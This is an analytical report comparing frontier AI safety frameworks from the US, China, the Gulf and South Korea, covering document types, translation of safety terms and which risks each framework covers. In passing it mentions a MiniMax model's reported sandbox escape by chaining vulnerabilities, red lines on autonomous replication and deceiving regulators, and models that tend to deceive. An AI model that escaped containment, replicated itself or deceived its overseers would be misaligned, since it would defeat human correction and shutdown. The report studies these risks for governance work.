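# Comparing the content of frontier AI safety frameworks from China, the Gulf, South Korea and the United States

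## Which documents are compared and what a frontier safety framework does

A frontier safety framework is a developer's published policy for identifying and managing severe risks from its most capable AI models. Examples of these risks include a model that helps someone build a biological weapon, one that automates attacks on critical infrastructure, and one that people can no longer reliably correct or shut down. The developer states which risks it watches for, what level of model ability triggers action, what safeguards follow and who decides. Developers in the United States published the first frameworks in 2023. Developers in the Gulf and South Korea followed, and the Chinese company DeepSeek published one in December 2026.

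*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), a study that scores these frameworks, defines them as documents that outline a developer's risk management practices and justify how those practices keep risk at an acceptable level. The justification is much harder to provide, since a developer can list tests and safeguards at length without giving any reason to think they are enough.

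A framework is easy to confuse with a system card, which reports test results for one model, or a usage policy, which lists what customers may not do with the model. A framework covers models the developer has not built yet, so it has to set thresholds and procedures instead of reporting results.

### From a named risk to a decision

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework is one example. In it, OpenAI names biological and chemical weapons as a risk and sets a capability threshold, the level of ability at which it treats a model as dangerous enough to need new safeguards. A model reaches the "High" threshold if it gives a novice (anyone with a basic technical background) meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat, beyond what the tools of 2021 already offered. Staff test new models against this threshold, and OpenAI commits not to deploy a model that reaches it until safeguards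 have sufficiently reduced the risk. At the higher "Critical" threshold, safeguards also apply during development, whether or not OpenAI plans a release. An internal Safety Advisory Group approves the threat models behind the thresholds, and the company's leadership makes the final decision.

Every step depends on the one before it. A threshold triggers only if a good test shows that the model has reached it, and a test that underestimates the model will miss this. Finally, someone has to judge the residual risk, which is the risk that remains after safeguards, and that judgement is less reliable if the same person is under pressure to release the model.

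Real frameworks often leave out some of these steps. METR, a US nonprofit that evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities and that introduced the idea of such policies in 2023, keeps a running comparison of them. In its edition of December 2025, METR (2025), in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, broke twelve published frameworks down into nine elements:

| Element | Frameworks containing it (of 12) |
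|---|---|
| Safeguards on deployed models | 12 |
| Accountability (internal or external oversight) | 12 |
| A policy for updating the document | 12 |
| Security of model weights against theft | 11 |
| Capability thresholds | 9 |
| Conditions for halting deployment | 9 |
| Timing and frequency of tests | 9 |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 |
| Tests designed to draw out a model's full ability | 7 |

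The three documents without capability thresholds came from the South Korean internet company Naver, the Canadian company Cohere and the US chipmaker NVIDIA, so the omission is not limited to non-Western companies. Only six of the twelve documents contained all nine elements, including the one from G42, an Abu Dhabi technology group. Naver's contained five. These totals show only whether each element is present, so a vague sentence about halting development is scored the same as a precise one.

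### The Seoul Commitments

The push to publish safety frameworks came from the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, where sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments (the Seoul Commitments). Four more joined later. The signatories promised to publish a framework before the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025. They also promised to define thresholds at which severe risks would become intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below them. The commitments are voluntary, and no body enforces them. The deadline still seems to have mattered, since Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and G42 all published in February 2025.

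Compliance was uneven, though. All twelve developers on METR's December 2025 list of published frameworks had signed, but eight other signatories had not published one by then. Nine of the eleven US signatories had published a framework, compared with only two of the seven from China, the Gulf and South Korea (G42 and Naver). The other five were Samsung, Abu Dhabi's Technology Innovation Institute, and the Chinese developers Zhipu (now Z.ai), MiniMax and 01.AI. These numbers are too small to support much of an explanation for the difference, but they do show that signing the Seoul commitments is poor evidence that a developer has published a framework.

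The reverse also holds. DeepSeek was not among the twenty signatories and has published a policy anyway.

### Four kinds of document

Titles are a bad guide in this field. The company xAI has a *Risk Management Framework*, the research institute Shanghai AI Laboratory has a *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, and a Chinese standards committee, which is a state body, has an *AI Safety Governance Framework*. The three documents differ considerably in what they commit anyone to.

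The central case is a company's own policy, in which the organisation that trains the model states what it will do, and outsiders can later check its conduct against the text. The US frameworks are of this kind, as are those of G42, Naver and DeepSeek.

A research institute's template is advice to developers about what their policies should contain. The main Chinese example is by Shanghai AI Laboratory, a nonprofit research institute, and Concordia AI, a social enterprise that works on AI safety, which released version 1.0 in July 2025. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) describes it as an exemplar for developers of general-purpose models to adopt. People probably cite it as "China's framework" because its contents are often closer to a US framework than anything a Chinese company had published at the time, but it does not bind developers that have not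 adopted it.

In November 2026 Concordia AI and Z.ai issued a companion document for open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, run and alter outside the developer's control. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) is a template, not Z.ai's own policy, although three of its eight named contributors work at Z.ai. It addresses recommendations to AI developers in general and invites others to build on them, but nowhere commits Z.ai to following them. It also describes how Z.ai released its model GLM-5.3 in stages in August 2026: vetted security partners tested it first, wider access and an API (a paid connection through which the developer keeps control) came next, and the full weights came last. This is useful evidence of how Z.ai handled one release, but it does not commit the company to handling later models the same way.

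A joint industry pledge, such as the Seoul Commitments, is shorter and more general than a company's own safety framework, and many companies sign the same text. In December 2024, a group of Chinese AI companies, including DeepSeek, signed a domestic counterpart organised through China's Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). A newer version goes further towards frontier risks. Its signatories promise to examine more closely how people might misuse AI in frontier fields, and to prevent such misuse in high-risk settings. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* calls this "a possible nod" to catastrophic misuse, which seems about right, since a company could make this promise without setting any threshold.

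State guidance comes from a public body and addresses the whole industry. The most important example here is the *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) from TC260, China's national cybersecurity standards committee. The framework's first two versions date from 2024 and 2025.

Some publications fit none of these descriptions. A World Internet Conference report of November 2026, by Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2026), in *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026*, recommends setting capability thresholds before deployment. Its contributors include staff of Alibaba Cloud, MiniMax, Baidu, Huawei and Ant Group, but the report should not be counted as those companies' position because it includes a note that its conclusions do not represent the views of any individual, institution or country.

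Sorting the documents this way makes it fairly clear which comparisons are fair. DeepSeek's and G42's policies can be compared with those of Anthropic or Microsoft. The Chinese industry commitments are better compared with the Seoul Commitments than with OpenAI's framework, which would make Chinese firms look unduly vague, since any joint pledge looks vague next to a single company's framework. The Shanghai AI Laboratory template is good evidence of what Chinese safety researchers recommend and a sensible standard for assessing Chinese companies, but it is weak evidence of what any company has committed to do. TC260's guidance is best compared with official texts elsewhere, such as the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI.

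### The documents in force

The table lists the latest version of each document that can be dated or placed with reasonable confidence. "US" means US-owned, so it includes Google DeepMind, whose headquarters are in London. "Non-Western" is shorthand for the Chinese, Gulf and South Korean documents and does not imply that they resemble one another.

| Author | Document | Version and date | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|
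| Anthropic | Responsible Scaling Policy | 3.0, February 2026 | Company policy |
| OpenAI | Preparedness Framework | 2, April 2025 | Company policy |
| Google DeepMind | Frontier Safety Framework | 3.0, September 2025 | Company policy |
| Meta | Advanced AI Scaling Framework | 2, after December 2025 | Company policy |
| Microsoft | Frontier Governance Framework | February 2025 | Company policy |
| Amazon | Frontier Model Safety Framework | February 2025 | Company policy |
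| xAI | Risk Management Framework | August 2025 | Company policy |
| NVIDIA | Frontier AI Risk Assessment | 2025 | Company policy |
| G42 (UAE) | Frontier AI Safety Framework | February 2025 | Company policy |
| Naver (South Korea) | AI Safety Framework | 2.0, 7 July 2026 | Company policy |
| DeepSeek (China) | AI Systemic Risk Management Policy (summary) | 3 December 2026 | Company policy |
| Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI | Frontier AI Risk Management Framework | 2.0, July 2026 | Template |
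| Concordia AI and Z.ai | Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework | November 2026 | Template |
| Chinese AI companies | AI safety commitments | December 2024, later revised | Joint pledge |
| TC260 (China) | AI Safety Governance Framework | 3.0, September 2026 | State guidance |

**United States.** The US entries are the most likely to go out of date because US developers revise these documents often. The table follows METR's December 2025 list for Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and NVIDIA, any of which may have issued a newer document since. Meta has published its *Advanced AI Scaling Framework v2*, which appears to succeed the *Frontier AI Framework* that METR recorded. In the newer document, Meta also names outcomes that it regards as potentially catastrophic but cannot yet measure rigorously enough to set thresholds for.

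Some US developers now have more than one relevant document. By June 2026, OpenAI had a *Frontier Governance Framework* as well as its *Preparedness Framework*, according to *From Risk Framework to Public Claim* (Samadi, 2026). Microsoft has long used the title *Frontier Governance Framework* for its only framework. Developers may have additional documents partly for legal reasons. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a framework and comply with it, and a company may prefer to keep the text it is legally accountable for separate from the one it wrote voluntarily.

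**The Gulf.** G42's *Frontier AI Safety Framework* is the only Gulf framework on METR's list. G42 developed it with METR itself and with SaferAI, a French nonprofit that rates AI developers' risk management, which may help explain why it closely fits METR's nine elements. G42's web page summarising the framework describes a rollout in three phases: governance structures in the first six months, scaled-up safeguards and monitoring by the end of the first year, and external collaboration after that. The full document is a separate download in English. The Technology Innovation Institute, which makes the Falcon models and signed the Seoul Commitments, is not on METR's list and seems not to have published a framework since.

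**South Korea.** Naver published its first framework, which it now calls the "Beta", in 2024. On 7 July 2026 it replaced it with *AI Safety Framework 2.0* (2026). The company's AI Safety Center manages the new framework, which is thirteen pages long in English. The 2024 text addressed the risks of frontier models, while the new one addresses services such as search summaries and shopping agents, many of which combine several models, some from other companies. Naver reasons, plausibly, that the same model can be harmless in one product and risky in another. As a result, the new document overlaps only partly with a US framework. Older comparisons that describe Naver's position on frontier models, including METR's from December 2025, are based on the 2024 text.

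Samsung signed the Seoul commitments but had published no framework by METR's count. LG and Kakao, which also build large language models, did not sign and are not on METR's list either. Both publish material on AI ethics, but these general principles are not a frontier framework because they do not tie a measured level of capability to a required safeguard.

**China.** DeepSeek published its policy in Chinese on 3 December 2026, in the "transparency centre" of its website. The title, 《DeepSeek AI系统性风险管理政策摘要》, means "Summary of DeepSeek's AI Systemic Risk Management Policy". The business daily 每日经济新闻 (2026) reports in *DeepSeek发布AI系统性风险管理政策* that DeepSeek describes the policy as an internal framework for assessing and managing the systemic risks of its models. DeepSeek and the EU use "systemic risk" to mean large-scale harm from the most capable general-purpose models.

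DeepSeek's summary may omit provisions that exist in its internal text, so a missing provision is weaker evidence there than in Microsoft's full framework, where it probably means Microsoft has not promised it. The summary does cover the whole sequence described above. Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy* (2026) reports four named risks, three tiers into which DeepSeek sorts unreleased models, safeguards that grow stricter with the tier, and a committee that must approve the release of open weights in the upper two tiers. This is a frontier safety framework by any reasonable definition, so earlier statements that DeepSeek has none are out of date.

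The document labelled "v1.5" that circulated in February 2026 belongs to a different series from the Shanghai AI Laboratory template. That document, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026), is a technical report in which researchers test models for dangers such as autonomous cyberattack, and it cites version 1.0 of the template. Version 2.0 of the template followed in July 2026. Its open-weight companion is about twenty pages long before the bibliography, while TC260's guidance takes up 48 pages in Chinese, followed by an English version in the same document.

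### Chinese developers without a framework of their own

No Chinese company was on METR's list in December 2025. The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index, an outside assessment of developers, stopped collecting evidence for its latest round in June 2026. DeepSeek's policy is the only clear change since then. The position of the other large developers in December 2026 appears to be as follows.

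Z.ai has co-written a template and staged a cautious release, but has not published a policy in its own name. MiniMax's position is similar. When it unveiled its M4 model in December 2026, it withheld some capabilities from the public version and offered them only to a limited set of research institutions in China, according to *Chinese AI firms strengthen security measures, including delaying release of parameters* (Ma, 2026) in the state-run Global Times. MiniMax gave reasons for that decision, including the model's ability to escape a sandbox (a sealed-off test environment) by chaining software vulnerabilities together, but a framework would have to state in advance which finding triggers which restriction.

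Alibaba, Tencent, ByteDance and Moonshot have no known framework either. The evidence here is weaker, since it consists only of their absence from METR's list and the lack of any widely noticed announcement since. DeepSeek published its policy in Chinese on a company web page, and a similar page from one of these four could go unnoticed abroad for a while. Alibaba Cloud's part in the World Internet Conference report does not count as a framework, for the reasons given above.

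These companies may still test their models for safety. According to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, DeepSeek had reportedly evaluated its models for self-replication and offensive cyber ability by late 2025, a year before it published a policy, but did not disclose the results. Other Chinese developers may well be doing something similar. Unless a developer publishes its policy, outsiders cannot tell what test result would make it hold a model back.

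## Finding the documents and translating their safety terms

Even when a framework is published, an analyst who reads it in translation or has only part of it can easily mistake differences in the text for differences in policy. For example, the analyst might count the frameworks that name "loss of control" as a risk. Naver's 2024 framework contains the phrase, but the English press release announcing it does not. For TC260's state guidance, the count depends on which of two Chinese phrases the analyst searches for.

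### The main terms

The hardest term to translate is *anquan* (安全), which means both safety and security. Translators have to choose between the two because English-language AI policy usually uses "safety" for accidents and unintended behaviour and "security" for protection against attackers. In 2025 the Standardization Administration of China issued a national standard for generative AI services, and its drafters translated the title as "Basic security requirements". The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University that translates Chinese policy documents, instead titled it *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*. CSET explains in a note that the drafters mainly discuss accidents and unforeseen problems rather than deliberate abuse or sabotage.

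Both "security" and "safety" can mislead as translations. "Security" suggests protection against hackers, while "safety", read alongside a frontier framework, suggests catastrophic risk. Much of the standard is about content. Providers may not collect from a data source if more than 5 percent of its content is "illegal and unhealthy", and at least 90 percent of sampled model outputs must be free of 31 listed risks. An analyst who counted Chinese safety rules by their English titles would probably overestimate how much frontier safety regulation China has.

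TC260 uses *anquan* even more broadly, for national security and China's diplomatic "security concept" (安全观) as well as for model failures. Under the English heading "Inherent safety risks of AI", where few English readers would look for trade policy, its Chinese text includes the danger that some countries will use export controls to cut off supplies of chips and software.

Korean *anjeon* (안전) has the same origin as Chinese *anquan* (安全) and can also mean either safety or security. Korean has a separate word for security, *boan* (보안), which reduces the ambiguity but doesn't remove it. NCSC and CISA's *안전한 AI 시스템 개발을 위한 지침* (2024), the Korean edition of a guide to "secure AI system development", translates "secure" with *anjeon*, although the Korean names of both agencies use *boan*. Naver has used both "safe" and "secure" in English. Its 2024 framework has a passage on "safe sovereign AI"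 (안전한 소버린 AI), where "sovereign AI" means AI built around a country's own language and culture, but the press release is headed "Secure Sovereign AI Ecosystem". Someone who read only the press release could infer that Naver was promising protection against intrusion or the theft of model weights, which the framework never discusses.

*Shikong* (失控) literally means "to lose control". In DeepSeek's policy, according to Yicai's Chinese report, it means people losing the ability to reliably steer, modify or shut down a model. TC260 also uses it for a single robot that goes out of control within a connected group, for example in an automated warehouse. If a translator always writes "loss of control", an English reader could mistake a passage about faulty robots for one about humanity's future. A search for *shikong* alone would also miss the passage where TC260 introduces the possibility of AI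 escaping human control as a category of risk, because TC260 uses a different phrase there, 脱离人类控制 (*tuoli renlei kongzhi*).

*Xitongxing fengxian* (系统性风险) means "systemic risk". In the passage that 每日经济新闻 quotes, DeepSeek treats it as interchangeable with "frontier risks", and the European Commission (2025) uses the English term in much the same way. But Chinese financial regulators use the phrase for threats to the whole financial system, and TC260 uses "systemic" for a fault that spreads from one robot to many. An English reader could therefore mistakenly think DeepSeek's policy is about market crashes or cascading failures. A reader who knows EU law might infer that DeepSeek has accepted the EU's legal category, but the wording alone does not support that inference.

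A red line (*hongxian*, 红线) usually suggests a flat prohibition. *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) cites a statement that uses the term this way. The statement came from a dialogue between scientists in Beijing, and its red lines include autonomous replication and deceiving regulators. DeepSeek instead uses the term for a limit on residual risk. According to the Chinese news site Phoenix Technology, DeepSeek may release the weights of its most capable models if its analysis confirms an internally recorded safety margin (安全裕度) between the residual risk and the red line. The article's headline, which says DeepSeek has set a "red line" for open-sourcing models, sounds like a ban on such releases. Yicai's Chinese report adds that the margin must be "sufficient" (充分), a word missing from Phoenix Technology's account,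 so even a reader of Chinese needs DeepSeek's own text to know how demanding the condition is.

The committee that oversees and implements DeepSeek's risk policy also has to approve some releases. Its name includes the term *keji lunli* (科技伦理), "science and technology ethics", which Yicai Global translates in full. If a translator shortens it to "ethics committee", readers will probably imagine an advisory panel on bias and values. An analyst looking for a "safety committee" at DeepSeek could miss it.

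### One Chinese word with two official translations

TC260's own English version of its Framework 3.0 uses two translations for the same Chinese term. The Chinese text sorts risks into those inherent in the technology, those that arise from its application, and *yansheng* (衍生) risks, which derive from AI's wider effects on society. In the English table of contents, *yansheng* risks are "Secondary safety risks from AI" in the chapter on risks and "derivative safety risks" in the chapter on countermeasures.

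The English headings use both "secondary" and "derivative" for the same category of risk. A reader might therefore conclude that TC260 offers no technical measures against secondary risks, and that it offers measures against derivative risks without defining them. "Secondary" also suggests lesser importance, although the category includes AI escaping human control, one of the gravest risks in any of the documents compared here. "Derivative" is closer to the Chinese, and "derived" would be clearer still.

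The same contents page has a smaller inconsistency. *Yingdui cuoshi* (应对措施), roughly "response measures", is translated as "countermeasures" in a chapter title and "safeguards" in the headings below it. Counting occurrences of "safeguard" to see how closely TC260's text resembles a US developer's would therefore partly measure the translator's choices.

### Naver's risk of "severe disempowerment"

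In its English press release of 17 June 2024, Naver named "severe disempowerment of the human species" and "misuse" as two risks from AI. In the Korean text of the framework, Naver (2024) calls the first one *tongjeryeok sangsil* (통제력 상실), "loss of control", and defines it as a serious risk that people will in future be unable to influence AI systems. The disempowerment phrase follows this definition in brackets, in English. The press release turned this explanatory phrase into the name of the risk.

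News outlets then repeated both names. Eastern Mirror's *Naver unveils AI safety framework to respond to possible risks* (2024), a wire story, uses the phrase "severe disempowerment of the human species". Asia Business Daily's *Naver Unveils AI Safety Practice Framework... Targeting Global Market with Safe AI* uses "loss of control risk". Readers of the first article could easily conclude that Naver is one of the most alarmed developers in the world.

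Naver's English text of the framework contains both phrases, so it settles the question of the name. It departs from the Korean in other places, though, and some of these matter more:

| Point | Korean framework (literal translation) | English framework | English press release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example of a special use | Developing biochemical substances | "Biochemical weaponization" | "Biochemical material development" |
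| When Naver may deploy a system | When it judges that measures have reduced the risk enough | When safeguards "have proven effective" | When risks are "adequately reduced" |
| Loss of control and performance | Not a risk that rises steadily with performance | Concern arises from the pace of AI's advance | No statement |
| Misuse | Abuse in areas where AI can cause danger | Manipulation "to catastrophic effect" | No description of severity |

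The difference in the first row changes the meaning of a rule. In both languages, Naver limits access for special uses to qualified or authorised users. This is a sensible restriction in the Korean version, where the example is a system for chemical research, but the English example makes Naver appear to offer weapons-making systems to authorised users, which it surely does not intend.

In the second row, the English wording makes the commitment look stronger. "Proven effective" is a standard of evidence, while the Korean only requires that someone judge the risk to be low enough. In the last two rows, Naver's Korean text attributes the worry about loss of control largely to society and considers it necessary to keep watching the risk. In the English text, Naver says that it takes the risk seriously and looks for "signs of alarm". An assessor who used only the English text would probably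 credit Naver with more concern about catastrophic risk than the Korean supports.

The English text of version 2.0 (Naver, 2026) builds on the "misuse" risks from 2024 and never mentions loss of control. Both points also need checking against the Korean. The omission of loss of control is probably a real change, since the new framework addresses services instead of frontier models. But given how much the English and Korean texts differed in 2024, an analyst should look for 통제력 상실 in the Korean version before reporting that Naver has dropped the risk.

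Naver also changed both the English translation and the scope of its term "special domain" (특수 영역). The 2024 Korean text gave biochemical development as an example, and the English text translated the term as "special use case". The 2.0 text in English uses "special domain", which Naver now defines as the areas where South Korea's AI Basic Act recognises "high-impact AI". A reader could miss the link between the two versions, or notice it and wrongly assume that the scope stayed the same.

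### Summaries, undated files and late translations

DeepSeek released its policy quietly. Sina Finance carried a report that web users had noticed a 12-page file dated "December 2026", with no day given. The file is a summary of an internal policy, and its title includes the word *zhaiyao* (摘要, "summary"). Several headlines left that word out, including Yicai Global's "China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy", so an English reader would naturally infer that the whole policy is public. Chinese journalists condensed DeepSeek's summary, and an English-language outlet condensed it again. A condition or exception can disappear at any of these steps, including DeepSeek's own summarizing.

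A document's text can be newer than the date on its cover. The cover of Naver's first framework dates its initial publication to 17 June 2024 and names the Naver AI Safety Center as its manager. According to version 2.0, Naver established that centre in March 2026, so someone must have changed the file more than twenty months after the cover date. An English web version from 7 August 2024 lacks the PDF's closing section on future plans, so English readers may not have had that section at the time. Without an archived copy from 2024, it is hard to tell what else Naver changed.

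Version 2.0 has a smaller discrepancy. Its cover is dated 7 July 2026, while Lee (2026), in *Naver Overhauls AI Safety Framework… Expands Scrutiny to Include Users and Services*, reports the announcement on 8 July. Both dates refer to the same version, although a database could easily list it twice.

These documents can be hard to find again. The filename of Naver's 2024 Korean framework is a string of random letters and digits, so readers have little to search for if the link breaks. Chinese organisations often announce documents on WeChat, where foreign search engines index little and account holders can delete posts. CSET handles this well by giving both the address of the Chinese original and a permanent archived copy.

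English versions also arrive late. The Chinese standard on generative AI services took effect on 1 November 2025, but CSET's translation is dated 28 May 2026. For over a year after the final standard came out, anyone who relied on CSET had only its translation of a much less detailed draft from May 2024. Unofficial translations also have no legal weight, and a Chinese regulator will apply the Chinese text. It is less clear which language prevails for company policies. Naver's 2024 framework does not specify this in either its Korean or its English version.

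### Who translates and tracks the documents

CSET mostly selects official documents, such as laws, standards and government plans. It translates them in full, names the translator and editor, and explains difficult words in notes. In one note, for instance, it explains that the word translated as "foreign" (境外) also covers Hong Kong, Macao and Taiwan. CSET also adds a short introduction, and in this case it doubts that China can enforce the stricter measures in such a competitive industry. That is CSET's opinion, and an analyst should not quote it as part of the standard.

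Concordia AI selects material on AI safety, including company practice and technical research, and publishes it in reports such as *State of AI Safety in China*. It knows the field well, but it also takes part in it and co-wrote both Chinese templates in this comparison. Its selection probably makes work on frontier risks look more prominent within Chinese AI policy than it is.

ChinAI is a newsletter by Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University. Ding mainly translates articles and commentary by Chinese journalists, scholars and industry figures, which are useful for following a debate but contain little about what binds a company. The Carnegie Endowment, a US think tank, publishes more analysis than translation and tends to focus on developments that matter for international policy. In a commentary on Chinese companies' safety commitments, it asked whether more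 Chinese signatures on the Seoul Commitments could help build a global industry consensus (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). None of the four systematically covers South Korea or the Gulf, so English readers of Korean documents rely heavily on the developers' own translations.

These choices can affect a study even when the researchers read the originals. Siddiqui and colleagues compared 44 US and Chinese documents in their original languages, which avoids most of the translation problems above. They found at least moderate overlap on every major category of risk except privacy. However, they took their government documents from Concordia AI's 2023 report and one other database. For companies, they compared model cards from three US developers with a broader Chinese set that included white papers. They collected the documents in April 2024, before any of the non-Western company frameworks existed.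 Their result is useful evidence of shared concerns but weak evidence about what frontier frameworks contain.

### "Not found" and "absent"

A provision counts as absent only if someone has read the complete text in force, in the original language, and searched it for the relevant term and its near-synonyms without success. Otherwise, it is "not found". A provision missing from DeepSeek's summary is "not found" because the internal policy may contain it. Loss of control in Naver's version 2.0 is also "not found" until someone has checked the Korean text. Frameworks from Alibaba, Tencent, ByteDance and Moonshot are "not found" as well.

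Chinese developers may do safety work without publishing it, as DeepSeek reportedly has. Experts cited by DIGITIMES attributed this discretion to the Chinese authorities' vigilance about AI threats and to companies' fear of hurting market confidence. Sarah Sun of the AI Governance Exchange, a Singapore nonprofit, noted that US companies, by contrast, publish risk assessments partly to support fundraising. If these explanations are right, a lack of published safety work is fairly good evidence that a US developer has nothing to show, but much weaker evidence that a Chinese developer has nothing. Likewise, the absence of Chinese developers from METR's list of published policies does not show whether any of them had an internal one.

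An analyst can avoid most of these problems with a short routine:

1. Archive the original on the day of reading, in every language the developer offers, and keep the file as well as the link.
2. Record the version, the date on the cover, the date of the announcement and whether the text is a full policy, a summary or a press account.
3. Quote the source term in its own script next to the English, at least for *anquan*, *shikong*, *hongxian* and their Korean counterparts.
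4. Compare two independent translations of any sentence that affects the result. If they differ on the strength of a duty, ask a fluent reader to check the original.
5. Mark each missing provision as "not found" or "absent", and list the texts and search terms behind that label.

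## The risks each framework covers

A framework's list of risks limits what the rest of the document can do. For example, DeepSeek rates each new model separately in every risk area on its list instead of using an overall benchmark ranking, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026). A danger outside those areas gets no rating, so it cannot move a model into a stricter tier.

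Most of the developers compared here list biological weapons and cyberattacks as risks. They differ much more on whether to include nuclear weapons, manipulation, the automation of AI research, and ordinary harms such as discrimination.

The first table covers the five US developers whose frameworks the Future of Life Institute summarised in November 2025. Anthropic and Meta have since replaced their frameworks, so their columns describe earlier versions. A dash means "not found", as defined in the previous section.

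| Risk | Anthropic (2.2) | OpenAI (2) | Google DeepMind (3.0) | Meta (1.1) | xAI (August 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Nuclear and radiological | Yes | For further research | Yes | – | – |
| Cyberattack | Under evaluation | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Harmful manipulation | Considered and left out | – | Yes | – | – |
| Loss of control or misalignment | – | Long-range autonomy, for further research | Exploratory | – | Yes |
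| Automation of AI research | Yes | Yes | Yes | – | – |
| Wider social or content harms | – | – | – | – | – |

The second table covers the non-Western documents. Its last column describes the Shanghai template, based on the account of version 2.0 in Tse and colleagues' open-weight companion.

| Risk | DeepSeek (2026) | G42 (2025) | Naver (2024) | Naver 2.0 (2026) | Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI (2.0) |
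|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical | Yes | Biological only | Only as an example of a special use | – | Biological |
| Nuclear and radiological | – | – | – | – | – |
| Cyberattack | Yes | Yes | – | – | Yes |
| Harmful manipulation | Yes | Possible later addition | Within "misuse" | – | Yes |
| Loss of control or misalignment | Yes | Autonomy, as a possible later addition | Yes | – | Yes |
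| Automation of AI research | Within loss of control | – | – | – | – |
| Wider social or content harms | – | – | – | Yes | Accidents and systemic risks |

G42's summary page lists two abilities that the company monitors for: help with developing biological weapons and the automation of cyberattacks. It describes autonomous operation and advanced manipulation only as "potential future additions", so G42 does not yet cover autonomy, contrary to a common impression. METR credited G42 with all nine elements of a framework, but that score does not reflect how few risks the elements apply to.

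### Biological, chemical and nuclear weapons

All five US developers and DeepSeek name both chemical and biological weapons. G42 mentions only biological ones, and Tse and colleagues' list of the areas where the Shanghai template sets red lines includes biological threats but not chemical ones. The gap may be small in practice, since a company that tests whether its model helps with pathogens will probably look at toxins too, although G42's wording doesn't commit it to doing so.

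The developers differ more clearly on nuclear and radiological weapons. Anthropic (in version 2.2) and Google DeepMind group them with biological and chemical weapons. OpenAI puts them in a separate group of "research categories" that need further work, and DeepSeek doesn't name them. This omission is the main difference between DeepSeek's four risks and the four that the EU's Code of Practice always requires developers to consider.

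A plausible reason to leave out nuclear weapons is that fissile material is scarce and closely guarded, so a model's advice removes only a small part of the difficulty. This reason is weaker for radiological weapons, because hospitals and factories hold radioactive sources. Chinese policymakers do not generally overlook the subject. The Carnegie Endowment noted that TC260, in version 2.0 of its guidance, warned about AI spreading knowledge of nuclear, biological, chemical and missile weapons.

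Combining chemical and biological risks under one heading can also hide differences between them, and a single rating for both would not show which needed attention. Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026), which DeepSeek commissioned but had no power to revise, treats the two separately. The model beat human baselines on some biological benchmarks, and the evaluators thought it could lower the knowledge barrier for tasks such as fixing failed laboratory procedures. In chemistry it showed extensive knowledge but did not match the strongest models in the comparison.

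### Help with a cyberattack, or an attack by the model

"Cyberattack" can mean that a model helps a person attack a computer system or that it carries out the attack itself. Concordia AI found that DeepSeek V4 Pro could help users find and exploit software vulnerabilities but could not complete an attack on a live target on its own. A developer concerned only with autonomous attacks would therefore have little to do about this model, while one concerned with help to attackers would already need safeguards.

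DeepSeek seems to be concerned mainly with AI helping attackers. Yicai's Chinese report on the policy describes AI lowering the barrier to entry for malicious actors in both cyberattacks and biological attacks. Shanghai AI Laboratory's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* focuses instead on AI carrying out attacks autonomously. It puts its cyber tests under the heading "Autonomous Cyber Attack", and its February 2026 edition added 17 difficult scenarios. G42's phrase, "enabling automated cyberattacks", fits either meaning, because the automation could be in the model or in an attacker's own tools.

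A definition based on how much a model helps an attacker will usually trigger safeguards earlier than one based on autonomous attacks, so it is more cautious. It is also harder to test, because evaluators can see whether an autonomous attack succeeded, but to measure help they need to estimate what the attacker could have done without the model.

DeepSeek weighs the possible misuse of open weights against their benefit to security teams, which can run the model on their own machines, according to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026). The argument is reasonable, since a vulnerability has to be found before anyone can repair or exploit it. But it also makes the frameworks harder to compare, because two developers could agree on what a model can do and still disagree on how much cyber risk it poses.

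### Manipulation

In China, DeepSeek's framework and the Shanghai template both include harmful manipulation, whereas Google DeepMind is the only one of the five US developers in the table to give it its own category. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that several developers added sections on manipulation in 2025, so the practice was already spreading before DeepSeek published its framework.

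Anthropic considered including highly persuasive AI in version 2.2 but, after consulting experts, judged it "not yet sufficiently understood to include in the current commitments". This is a fair objection, because a developer that can't measure persuasion reliably can't say when a model has become too persuasive. But a developer that waits for a good measure makes no commitment to act in the meantime. Naming the risk and admitting that the tests are poor seems better than leaving it out, if the developer says which decisions those tests can affect.

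The documents define manipulation differently. Google DeepMind classes it as misuse, which puts the emphasis on a person using the model against others. According to Yicai, DeepSeek is concerned with AI changing people's beliefs or behaviour on a large scale through persuasion and deception, which would also fit a model acting without a person directing it. Tse and colleagues also include synthetic text, images and video that carry no detectable label. This broader definition overlaps with disinformation and deepfakes, which many developers treat as ordinary content problems.

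### Being able to deceive and tending to deceive

According to Yicai, DeepSeek also holds that systemic risk depends on a model's capabilities, its behavioural tendencies, the resources it can use and the setting it runs in. For example, the company distinguishes a model that can deceive but has no tendency to do so from one that has both the ability and the tendency. It therefore plans to test capability, tendency and the effectiveness of safeguards separately, Phoenix Technology reports.

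Like DeepSeek's framework, xAI's covers both what a model can do and how it tends to behave. It separates "dual-use capabilities", such as offensive cyber skills, from "concerning propensities", such as a tendency to deceive the user. The EU's Code of Practice also tells developers to consider both, but OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's frameworks focus mostly on capabilities.

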